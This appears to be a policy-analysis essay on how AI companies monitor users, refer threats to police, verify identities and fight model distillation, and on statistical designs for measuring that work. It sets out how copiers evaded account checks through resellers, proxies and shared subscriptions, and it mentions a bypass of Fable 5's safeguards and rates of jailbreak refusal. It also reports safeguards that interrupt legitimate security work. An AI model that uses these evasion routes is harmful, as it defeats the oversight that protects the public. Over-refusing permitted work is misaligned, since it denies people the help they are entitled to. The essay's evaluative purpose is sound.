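OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. One covers a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other covers a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, whom authorities accuse of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

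The police held the farmer for 54 days. A court ordered his release, which was not an acquittal, and he left custody on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, not what ChatGPT wrote back.

He was arrested on about 20 June, counting back 54 days from his release. OpenAI must have made the referral before then, so the best-known example in its post is not one of the 200 referrals it made from July to September.

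The lawyer's point about the missing replies could matter a lot. On its own, "How would he do it without the neighbours hearing?" reads like planning, but it would read like a question about the plot if ChatGPT had just written the opening of a crime story and asked what should happen next. No public evidence suggests that anything like this happened in the farmer's case, but a court would need both sides of the conversation to rule it out.

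The other arrest followed messages to Anthropic's Claude. According to the arrest report, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, wrote on 26 September 2026 that she intended to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning she mentioned getting a new gun and a "last chance". Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, and staff reviewed them and told the police. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled the case. The company's policy allows it to disclose user data without a court order if it believes this may help avert imminent death or physical harm.

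The sheriff said the woman told officers that she used AI like a "diary". *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that prosecutors are handling an accusation that she made a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida.

When measuring prevention, a report is a true alarm if the person would otherwise have attempted violence. Nobody can observe what the person would have done, so investigators have to look for preparations outside the chat.

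| | Farmer in Brazil | Woman in Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Would suggest a true alarm | Earlier threats to the boy, or steps to obtain a weapon | A recently bought gun, or signs that she had studied the building |
| Would suggest a false alarm | Replies from ChatGPT showing that the plans were fiction, or proof that someone else used the account | No gun, and a long habit of writing such things without acting on them |
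| Would settle little | His release before trial | A conviction for the written threat alone |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the woman's offence consists of writing the threat, a jury could convict her without deciding whether she would have gone to the sheriff's office. A company that counted convictions as successes would still count her case as a prevented shooting. It could also make the opposite mistake by treating dropped charges as a false alarm, when she may have intended to carry out the threat at the time she wrote it.

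Both cases may also turn out to fall between true and false alarms, with a person who was in serious trouble and needed help but would not have killed anyone. A visit from a nurse or a relative might have been enough. Such cases should have their own category, because a count of only true and false alarms would force them into one or the other.

### What school monitoring has found

American schools have more experience with this kind of alert. Many use software, such as Gaggle's, that scans what pupils write in their school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm and alerts staff. Schools can learn more about the result of an alert than an AI company can, because they know the pupil and can talk to her the same day.

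Sharon Lurye of the Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, and reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework, so Gaggle's precision was a little over a third. That figure is generous because an "issue" could be anything staff thought deserved attention, and very few of the remaining incidents can have involved a planned attack.

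The consequences of an alert can be severe. Lurye reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. These may have saved some pupils' lives. But doctors and police can hold someone for assessment on suspicion, so the figure shows how seriously adults took the alerts, not how often the alerts were right. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl and held her overnight in a cell after her school's software flagged an offensive joke she had made in an online chat.

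The evidence on prevention is limited. In 2023, Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, studied the use of school monitoring software for suicide risk and found little research on its accuracy or benefits. School staff told them that the software had identified pupils in danger whom nobody else had noticed. These accounts deserve some weight because the staff knew the pupils and what the school had already tried. But they cannot show how many pupils would have got help anyway, or how many stopped writing about their feelings on a school laptop.

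Schools get about two non-issues for every real issue, even with teachers nearby. A company reporting strangers to a distant police force should expect to do worse at the same threshold. OpenAI's threshold is presumably much higher, which should reduce the share of false alarms, so the Kansas figure can't be used to estimate how many of the 200 referrals were mistaken.

### Whether companies should have to report

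Canada's privacy law does not require companies to tell the police about illegal or troubling behaviour. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national minimum threshold for reporting. He argues that AI companies cannot be trusted to set their own, particularly when they face no consequences for failing to meet it.

Companies' incentives support his position, because an innocent customer who is reported finds out and may go to the newspapers, while the public usually never hears about a company's failure to report a dangerous one. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. A legal duty to report would also spare reviewers from weighing a stranger's life against their employer's reputation. The plaintiffs say this happened in June 2025, which OpenAI denies.

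Jay Edelson, the lead lawyer for the victims and their families, argues that these conversations differ from web searches. "This is technology where the chatbot is helping plan murders," he said, as quoted by Claims Journal (2026). If a chatbot gives such help, its maker has a stronger duty to act than the operator of a search engine that returned a list of gun shops. But a duty to stop the chatbot from helping, which a company can meet by making the model refuse, is separate from a duty to report the user.

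Victims can also point out that reviewers have already read the conversation by the time they consider a referral. The user has lost that privacy whether or not anyone calls the police, and it seems perverse to accept the intrusion and then not use what the reviewers learned.

The civil-liberties reply is that calling the police adds a much larger intrusion than the review itself. When a reviewer reads a chat and dismisses it, the user loses some privacy but will probably never know. A referral can send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or put a man in jail for 54 days before any trial. Police had apprehended the Tumbler Ridge attacker for assessment several times, and this did not prevent the attack.

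A legal duty to report could also make the reports worse. If the law punishes companies for missed reports but not for mistaken ones, their legally safest policy is to report everything. More reports can help, as they may have when the REPORT Act led platforms to report more suspected child sex trafficking. But very few people who write threats of violence act on them, so the additional reports would contain a much smaller share of real cases.

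Users may respond by keeping violent thoughts to themselves. The woman in Florida apparently wrote to Claude as she would have written in a diary, and people who read about her arrest may decide not to do the same. Some of them will be harmless and will lose a place to calm down, and ChatGPT does try to de-escalate such conversations and direct people to help. Others will be dangerous, and the company will no longer be able to detect them. A duty to report could therefore reduce both false and correct reports, and the two sides would disagree about whether the drop was a success.

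It also matters which police force gets the report. OpenAI operates around the world and lists threats against public officials among the dangers it watches for. A government that jails its critics could demand that OpenAI report remarks about its ministers as it would report a threat to a Canadian school. OpenAI would find it harder to refuse if Canada had already made reports of threats compulsory.

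Based on what is publicly known, OpenAI should have reported the June 2025 account. Its staff thought the case was close enough to discuss, the police had a file on the user, and Canadian law gave the police options short of charging her with a crime. These are good reasons to report similar close calls, but they don't justify a much lower threshold for everyone, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other users that would catch. If Canada sets a minimum threshold, it could start by requiring companies to disclose how many cases they considered and decided not to refer.

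## Identity checks for access to powerful AI models

The Tumbler Ridge attacker evaded her ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI didn't know was hers. A passport check on every new account might have stopped her, or at least forced her to use someone else's identity. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic checks every user's identity. Anthropic says it mainly asks for identification from users whose accounts look suspicious, while OpenAI offers security professionals more capable models if they prove who they are.

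### Who has to show a passport to use Claude

Anthropic has used the firm Persona to check some Claude users' identities since April 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic's privacy policy has covered a facial geometry template since July, in addition to the identity document and selfie. The template is a set of measurements that software can use to recognise the same face in another picture. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Persona keeps the images, but Anthropic's staff can view them on Persona's system, for example to review an appeal.

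It isn't clear who has to take the check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* mentions access to certain capabilities, routine integrity checks and "other safety and compliance measures", which could cover almost anyone. But in June a spokesperson described only a small subset of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned and who could use the check to appeal. He did not say how many there were, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic更新隐私政策，部分Claude用户需上传证件完成身份核验* (2026).

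Even the number of people who failed the check would be hard to interpret. Suppose Anthropic asks 1,000 flagged users for identification, and 600 pass, 100 fail and 300 never reply. The company could report that the check had stopped 400 suspicious accounts, but the 300 would include both fraudsters and people who don't want to send a face scan to an outside firm they have never heard of. Some of the 600 who passed with valid identification might be planning serious harm.

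### More capability for verified defenders

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, uses a person's identity as additional evidence of why they are making a request. A request to find the weak point in a piece of software could come from someone who wants to fix it or from someone who wants to break in, and both may use the same words.

The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April OpenAI added further tiers, described in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that individuals send a photo of a government document through Persona and anyone who wants the best tools has to fill in another application. In September OpenAI restricted access to its new model, GPT-6 Astra, more tightly.

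| User | What the user provides | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account holder | Usually no identity document | General models with the standard safeguards |
| Verified individual | A government identity document | Existing models that interrupt security work less often |
| Customer in the highest tier | Further evidence of being a defender | GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less and can analyse software without its source code |
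| Selected Astra tester | OpenAI's approval | Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities |

An identity check is only one of several conditions for access. In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI wrote that users of more capable models should also be subject to legal attestations, security commitments, abuse reporting and monitoring. OpenAI may also limit the use of its more permissive models under zero data retention, because it can't see what the customer is doing. If verified users commit little misuse, it will therefore be hard to tell how much of this is due to the identity check and how much to the monitoring. Security professionals may also have been unlikely to misuse the models anyway.

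### Astra's refusal rate

Astra can find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI reported testing attempts to get forbidden cybersecurity help. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

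The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement that OpenAI credits to new training techniques. But the test measured how a model responds to a set of prompts, so the result would be the same if OpenAI had never checked anyone's identity.

An identity check could still matter, because it may limit how many attempts a person gets. Suppose OpenAI bans a user after five forbidden requests, and each request has an independent 8.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.915⁵, or about 36%. If the user can open three more accounts, he gets 20 attempts, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%. The refusal rate is 91.5% in both cases. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and OpenAI can learn to recognise attackers, but the example shows that a check could greatly reduce misuse without changing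 the refusal rate.

The refusal rate also doesn't show how many attackers pass the identity check and get a model that refuses less. To estimate what the check adds, OpenAI would have to count the banned users the check kept out and subtract the misuse by people the company wrongly trusted.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk and monitors them across conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The verified tiers are supposed to reduce this disruption, but OpenAI has not said how often its safeguards interrupt legitimate work for verified or unverified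 users.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented.

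Anthropic said it could not technically block only foreigners at short notice, and switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

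Anthropic's existing identity checks were little help because most users had never gone through one. An IP address suggests a user's location but not their citizenship, and many of the documents Anthropic accepts, such as driving licences, usually don't state the holder's nationality. To obey the order without shutting everyone out, the company would have needed proof of citizenship from every user of the two models. This would have been far more intrusive than asking a few flagged users for a document.

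The suspension was also an unplanned experiment on displacement. Harmless and malicious users lost access to the same two models on the same evening, for a reason unrelated to anything they had done. The models were unavailable for 18 days before they were permitted again. If misuse moved to other models, it should have risen there after 12 June and fallen again in July.

Suppose Anthropic flagged 1,000 dangerous cybersecurity requests a week on Fable and Mythos before the order. During the suspension, it flags 350 more a week than usual on its other models, and competitors together flag 250 more than usual on theirs. Then at least 600 of the 1,000 requests moved to other models. The people who made the other 400 might have given up, waited for the models to return, or used a downloadable model, where nobody was counting requests. The true displacement would be between 60% and 100%.

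Anthropic could have checked on its own whether accounts with flagged requests on Fable began sending similar ones to Opus, and it probably still could, using the flagged chats it has kept. Measuring how much misuse moved to competitors would require daily figures from OpenAI, Google and others. These companies would all have to count the same kinds of request, because one with a more sensitive classifier would appear to receive more of the displaced misuse. They would also have to report ordinary programming requests, because many harmless customers presumably switched too, and some of them do security work that sets off classifiers.

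None of the companies appears to have published such a comparison. Fable and Mythos were so new that their use may still have been growing, which would make the weeks before 12 June a poor baseline. Eighteen days is also short enough that someone planning an attack could have waited, and a burst of flagged requests in early July would suggest that many did.

The most useful result would have been an upper limit on how much harm an identity check could block, because switching off a model blocks every attacker who uses it, including those who could pass a check. If nearly all the misuse had moved to other models, even a perfect identity check for Fable alone could not have blocked much harm. The check might still deter people who fear that the police could trace them, and it would leave the model available to defenders, who lost access in June along with everyone else.

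### Organised groups with thousands of accounts

The best evidence on how well account checks withstand organised groups comes from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but US companies prohibit competitors from doing it. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so losing one account had little effect on them. Resellers ran large networks of accounts, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24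 hours.

These accounts got past ordinary sign-up checks before Anthropic began asking for passports, so they aren't evidence that passport checks fail. But Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its routes for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, and it tightened verification for all three. Trusted Access faces a similar risk, because offering researchers better terms gives fraudsters a reason to pose as researchers.

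A government advisory offers a slightly better test. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. They said Moonshot had extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Fable 5 was one of Anthropic's newest models in June, two months after the identity checks began, so Moonshot probably did this while the checks were in force. If so, checking some users did not stop it, but nobody has tested whether checking all of them would.

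The advisory also describes ways to avoid an identity check. The companies sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that hid the users' details, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. In such cases, an identity check identifies whoever opened the account, who may never have used it. The three immediate steps the agencies recommended were detecting unusual activity, subtly altering answers to suspected copiers, and sharing information between companies; they did not include passport checks.

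On 30 September OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had found a group extracting its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that users don't normally see. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI blamed Moonshot. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July, just after the suspension of Fable 5 ended. If the group had come to OpenAI because it had lost access to Fable 5, it would probably have arrived in June, though it may have been active before OpenAI noticed.

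OpenAI now bans whole networks of linked accounts at once, totaling thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Like other ban counts, this figure doesn't show whether the networks replaced the accounts they lost.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. This figure is more useful than a count of closed accounts because it measures how much data copiers obtained. The range is wide, since copiers would keep ten times as much data after a 90% cut as after a 99% cut. We would need a breakdown by method to tell how much of the reduction came from closing accounts.

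Some of the copying may have moved from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to Google's. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that Chinese developers have turned to Google's newest models since Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down. But they might have targeted Gemini 4 even if Claude had remained easy to copy, because Gemini 4 was new and MiniMax had shown how quickly copiers go after a new model.

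A defence built into the model may prevent copying of its reasoning better than account checks do, without requiring users to prove their identity. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). If this holds against real attackers, identity checks would add little to preventing this kind of copying.

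### Bans that last, and access for defenders

Organised groups that copy AI models are probably the hardest for identity checks to stop. A state-backed company can pay thousands of people to let it use their names. At a hypothetical $50 per identity, 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million, which a large AI developer could afford but many spammers could not.

An identity check wouldn't initially block a lone attacker, who needs only one account and can open it with his own passport. It would hinder him after a ban, because he would have to find someone else willing to show their face. It might also make him reconsider before he started, because the police could find him. After South Korea introduced its real-name rule, swearing fell on the forum where users had previously felt anonymous. This offers some support for a deterrent effect, though people planning serious crimes may respond differently.

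To recognise a banned person who comes back, a company has to keep something that identifies them for as long as the ban lasts. It could keep a coded version of the document number instead of the picture, but the number changes when the person renews the document. A facial template would work for longer but is more sensitive. Milder methods include limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, which OpenAI began doing in early November, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). The added benefit of a passport check is catching the returning users whom such limits miss.

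The most convincing benefit of identity checks may be that more defenders get access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. A company that cannot check who its users are must either give a dangerous capability to everyone or limit it to a few customers it already trusts. A small hospital's security team is unlikely to be one of those customers. OpenAI could measure this benefit by counting the serious flaws that verified users found and fixed with help that the ordinary model would have refused to give.

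### Exclusion, mistakes and stolen documents

Some people lose access even though they haven't misused a model. In October several Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Some Chinese passport holders described similar closures, but others kept their accounts.

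Anthropic's rules depend on where customers live and who owns a company, not on citizenship, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. So either the suspensions had a cause other than nationality, or Anthropic was treating a passport as a sign of where someone lived. The complaints aren't enough to tell how common the problem is, because people who pass a check rarely post about it. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the rate of suspensions after verification for each nationality, with the reasons for them.

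Lasting bans also make mistakes more serious. 机器之心 reported that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" because he had been reverse engineering software, then apologised and restored his account 11 days later. Today someone in his position can open another account while waiting, but could not if the ban were tied to their face. If companies also shared their lists of banned users, one mistake could shut that person out of several products. Anthropic already reverses many bans on appeal, so this problem would not be rare if every ban followed the person.

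The identity data is itself a target for theft. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) reports concerns about the face scans. People can't replace their face the way they can replace a stolen passport, and Illinois and some other states give such data special legal protection. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, so a single breach there could expose customers of both companies. Such a breach can be large, as when 35 million people's data was stolen in South Korea.

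A breach of the identity records would mostly harm innocent people. An attacker who had used someone else's identity would lose little, but cybersecurity defenders who had submitted their own documents would have them exposed, possibly along with the fact that they work on the security of a bank or a power station.

### Downloadable models as substitutes

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer can't check their identity, read their prompts or close their account. Identity checks are therefore useful only while the models that require them can do something dangerous that downloadable models can't.

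That period is probably short. The best downloadable models are Chinese and trail the strongest American ones by months. Moonshot has released Kimi models for anyone to download, and according to the US agencies, by September it had used data from Fable 5 to train a new one. Training on a model's answers can reproduce some, but not all, of its abilities without the original safeguards. OpenAI wrote in April that advanced cybersecurity capability will "almost certainly" become available worldwide, and that criminals can already get meaningful help from less capable models.

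OpenAI has an interest in both parts of this argument, since it sells access to defenders and wants to stop competitors from copying its models. But the first part is more credible because it counts against OpenAI's own checks as much as anyone's. In June, Anthropic made the related argument that other public models, including GPT-5.5, had capabilities similar to those that worried the government. If that was right, an attacker shut out of Fable 5 could have switched to another company's product without even downloading a model.

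A few months' delay can still be valuable. If a gated model finds a flaw in a widely used browser, the developer can fix it before attackers have a model that could find it. The check then permanently prevents harm from that flaw, even after attackers get an equally capable model. Astra found two unknown flaws during one of OpenAI's tests, and the company began reporting them to the software's maintainers. But the delay helps only if defenders use it. Many hospitals and water companies run old software that they rarely update, and for them a six-month delay may only postpone an attack.

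Protecting a model's reasoning might lengthen the delay. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained some models on a stronger model's exact reasoning and others, built from the same base model, on its answers and summaries of its reasoning. The models trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元. Copiers who can collect only the visible answers should therefore end up with less capable models, but the experiment doesn't show how many months this would add.

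Developers could measure how long identity checks delay general access to a capability by running the best downloadable models on the tests they use to decide which capabilities need a check. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI built a second version from 20 more recent flaws in case Astra had seen the originals in training. If OpenAI ran each new downloadable model on both versions and published the scores, outsiders could see how long Astra's restrictions had kept a capability out of general reach. OpenAI would need to test the downloadable models with their safeguards removed, because attackers can remove those safeguards.

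## How a developer could measure the benefit

OpenAI and Anthropic could measure much of what their published figures omit. Monitoring programmes elsewhere varied greatly in how well they could be evaluated, mostly because of four factors.

| Programme | Independent record of the outcome? | Comparison group? | Did people adapt? | Count of the unique contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS COVID-19 app | Yes, from national testing | Yes, neighbouring areas with lower uptake | Some switched off contact tracing | An estimate, partly from assumed values |
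| COVIDSafe (Australia) | Yes, from testing and interviews | No | Little sign of it | Yes, 17 contacts in New South Wales |
| Israel's phone tracking | Yes, from testing | No, it covered the whole country | Some avoided phones registered in their names | One early count of 4,089 cases |
| NSA phone records | Partly, in the agencies' case records | No | Unknown | Yes, case by case |
| German data retention | Yes, in crime statistics | Weak: other years and Switzerland | Some investigators suspected it | No |
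| Age checks on pornography sites | Partly, in search and tracking data | Yes, American states without the law | Yes, with VPNs and other sites | No |
| Monitoring by AI companies | Rarely | None published | Yes, with new accounts and other models | Only for some child abuse images |

AI monitoring does worst, but the companies could improve two of the four columns by themselves, by creating a comparison group and recording which method found each case first. To learn about outcomes, they need help from victims, police and each other. They can't stop people from adapting to monitoring, but they can measure some of that adaptation.

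### Introducing a check in stages

The most direct way to learn whether a check reduces misuse is to apply it to some accounts before others. Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether asking new users for a passport reduces scams. It first defines what counts as a scam account and publishes its analysis plan. It then randomly assigns regions or types of account to start the check in either January or April, and compares the two groups between those months.

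The trial has to be large because misuse is rare. By convention, researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. They also want 5% significance, meaning that a useless check would have only a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. When misuse is rare, the required size is approximately:

*accounts per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

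p₁ is the share of accounts that commit the abuse without the check, and p₂ is the share that do so with it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance and power requirements. If 20 accounts in 100,000 commit the abuse without the check and the check cuts that by 20%, p₁ is 0.0002 and p₂ is 0.00016.

| Abuse without the check | Accounts per group to detect a 20% fall | Accounts per group to detect a 50% fall |
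|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100,000 | 1.8 million | 240,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.5 billion | 470 million |

ChatGPT easily has enough users for two groups of 1.8 million, but two groups of 3.5 billion would include most of the world's population. To detect a 20% fall in misuse, either trial needs about 350 cases in the group without the check and 280 in the group with it. Nobody could run a trial that waited for 350 massacres, so trials suit spam, fraud and other common abuse, where a company can wait for that many cases.

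Real trials need to be larger than the formula gives. One fraudster may run a thousand accounts, and counting them as a thousand separate cases would make the result look far more precise than it is, so the company should assign linked accounts together. Assigning whole regions also requires a larger trial, because accounts in the same region resemble one another. If each region had 100,000 accounts and the correlation between them were only 0.0001, the trial would need about 11 times as many accounts (1 + 99,999 × 0.0001), or nearly 200 regions in each group. Assigning individual accounts avoids this problem, but it lets a scammer who meets the passport check keep opening accounts until one isn't checked.

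The hardest part is measuring misuse equally well in both groups. A new classifier finds misuse that the old one missed, so a company that counted flags might conclude that the new classifier had increased misuse. The company could instead run the new classifier silently on both groups and act on the flags in only one, or have reviewers check a random sample from each. Victims' complaints would be a better measure still, because they don't depend on the company's detectors.

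Displacement also distorts the comparison. A scammer who moves from a region with the check to one without it lowers the count in the first and raises it in the second, so the difference between the regions counts the move twice, even though the check prevented no misuse. If the scammer moves to another company's chatbot, the misuse will appear to have been prevented unless that company shares its figures.

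### Cases just above and below a threshold

Companies that act on classifier scores already have some groups they can compare. If a classifier sends conversations that score 0.80 or more to a reviewer, users whose conversations score 0.79 are not reviewed, though they are nearly the same as users whose conversations score 0.80. If the two groups behave differently afterwards, the review is probably the cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

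Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) used it to study Facebook in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. Cheng worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. The researchers analysed 412 million comments that American adults posted in English between June and August 2022. Facebook's software scored comments for violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold, and it deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned their authors.

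For each user, the researchers took the first comment that fell within five percentage points of a threshold and counted how often Facebook hid or deleted that user's comments over the following weeks. Users broke the rules less often after a deletion, and this lasted. They also posted less, but that effect faded. Deletion also improved the behaviour of other people in the same thread if the thread had 20 or fewer comments at the time. Hiding a comment had no clear effect.

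The threshold did not divide the comments cleanly, since users could report a comment that scored below it and other systems could exempt one that scored above it. The calculation allows for this:

*effect of the intervention = jump in later misuse at the threshold ÷ jump in the share of cases that get the intervention*

Suppose reviewers read 10% of the conversations just below an AI company's threshold and 70% of those just above it. In the next month, 6.0% of the users just below make another harmful request, compared with 4.8% of those just above. The share of users who make another harmful request is 1.2 percentage points lower above the threshold, and the review rate is 60 points higher. Dividing 1.2 by 0.60 shows that a review reduces the chance of another harmful request by 2 percentage points.

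This design needs no experiment and withholds nothing from anyone, but it measures the effect only for borderline cases. A user who describes a planned shooting in detail probably scores far above the threshold, and a review may affect him very differently. The Facebook study also relied on Facebook's own detectors to measure later behaviour, so users who had learned to phrase their threats more carefully would have looked reformed. A banned account has no later conversations to count, so the company would have to look for new accounts linked to the same person.

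A developer could also compare users whose flags were reviewed quickly with users whose similar flags had to wait. For example, two flags might arrive on a Friday, and reviewers might reach one that evening and the other on Monday. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) used the time moderators took to respond in ChangeMyView, a debating community on Reddit, and found that users broke the rules less after a removal, at least in the short term. The comparison fails if reviewers deal with the most alarming cases first, as they should, but it could still work for routine cases that they handle in order of arrival.

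### Test accounts planted by an auditor

An outside auditor can plant accounts to test how much misuse the company misses, which neither trials nor thresholds show. Hired testers open 100 accounts over several months and behave like scammers or people planning an attack, following scripts that experts have compared with real cases. The company's reviewers don't know which accounts are tests. The auditor records how many of the test accounts the software flags, how many of those the reviewers dismiss, and how long each step takes.

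A system that catches all 100 planted accounts could still be missing about 3% of such accounts. With that miss rate, it would catch 100 in a row about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 planted accounts, with none missed.

A very small test can show that a fault exists but not how often it occurs. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. This shows that the alerts can fail, but the true failure rate for such conversations could be anywhere between about 7% and 93%.

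The auditor should also plant harmless accounts that look suspicious, such as a crime novelist's or a chemistry teacher's. Otherwise a system that flagged everyone would pass the test. Someone outside the review team must hold a sealed list of the test accounts and check it before any report goes to the police, so that officers don't visit a tester's home.

The scripts are the main weakness, since they contain only what the experts thought of. A system may catch all 100 planted accounts and still miss a person whose plan the experts didn't anticipate. New accounts may also differ from one that somebody has used for two years to plan meals and write emails, so testers should first give the planted accounts an ordinary history.

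### Estimating what two detectors both missed

A company can also estimate how much real misuse it missed if it has two separate ways of finding it. Suppose a classifier leads to 400 confirmed scam operations in a month, victims' complaints lead to 300, and 120 operations are on both lists. The complaints found 120 of the classifier's 400, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all the scams, their 300 cases must be 30% of the total:

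*estimated total = 400 × 300 ÷ 120 = 1,000*

The two lists contain 580 different operations (400 + 300 − 120), so about 420 of the estimated 1,000 were on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With these numbers, chance alone could put the estimated total anywhere from about 880 to 1,110.

The calculation assumes that a scam operation on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. That is often false because both methods find the blatant cases. Suppose there are 1,000 operations but the lists share 200 instead of 120. The company has found 500 and missed 500, but the formula gives a total of 600, which implies that it missed only 100.

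Similar detectors make this error much worse. When Mariaccia and colleagues tested plain harmful prompts, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both flagged all of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but only 30% and 20%, respectively, of the harmful requests for expert advice. If a company used these two models as its detectors on 100 requests of each type, and their mistakes within each type were unrelated, together they would miss 56 of the 200 requests, while the formula would estimate that they had missed about three.

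A classifier and victims' complaints are a better pair, since they depend on different evidence, but they can produce the opposite error, an estimated total that is too high. If the company bans every scammer the classifier finds, those scammers reach fewer victims who might complain, so the two lists overlap less. The company could avoid this by using only complaints about what happened before each ban. No version of the method can count a careful user whose requests all look innocent and whose victims never learn that AI was involved.

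### Replaying old cases with less data

A company that keeps flagged chats for two years should test how much it gains from keeping them longer than a month. It can have new investigators review confirmed cases again, with each team seeing a different amount of the record. One team sees the 30 days before the original decision, another sees six months, and a third sees everything. Each team decides what it would have done and when. The test should also include innocent users' accounts, because a shorter record might make harmless people look more suspicious.

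Suppose the teams reach the right decision in 170 of 200 serious cases with 30 days of records, in 190 with six months and in all 200 with two years. Keeping records for two years instead of six months then leads to the right decision in ten more cases, or 5% of the total. The company can weigh those ten cases against the number of people whose chats it keeps for the extra 18 months.

A developer could test identity data the same way. It could give investigators the files of 100 banned users who returned, with the passport matches removed, and ask them to link each user's old and new accounts by device, payment card or behaviour. If they succeed in 95 cases, the passport match was needed in the other five.

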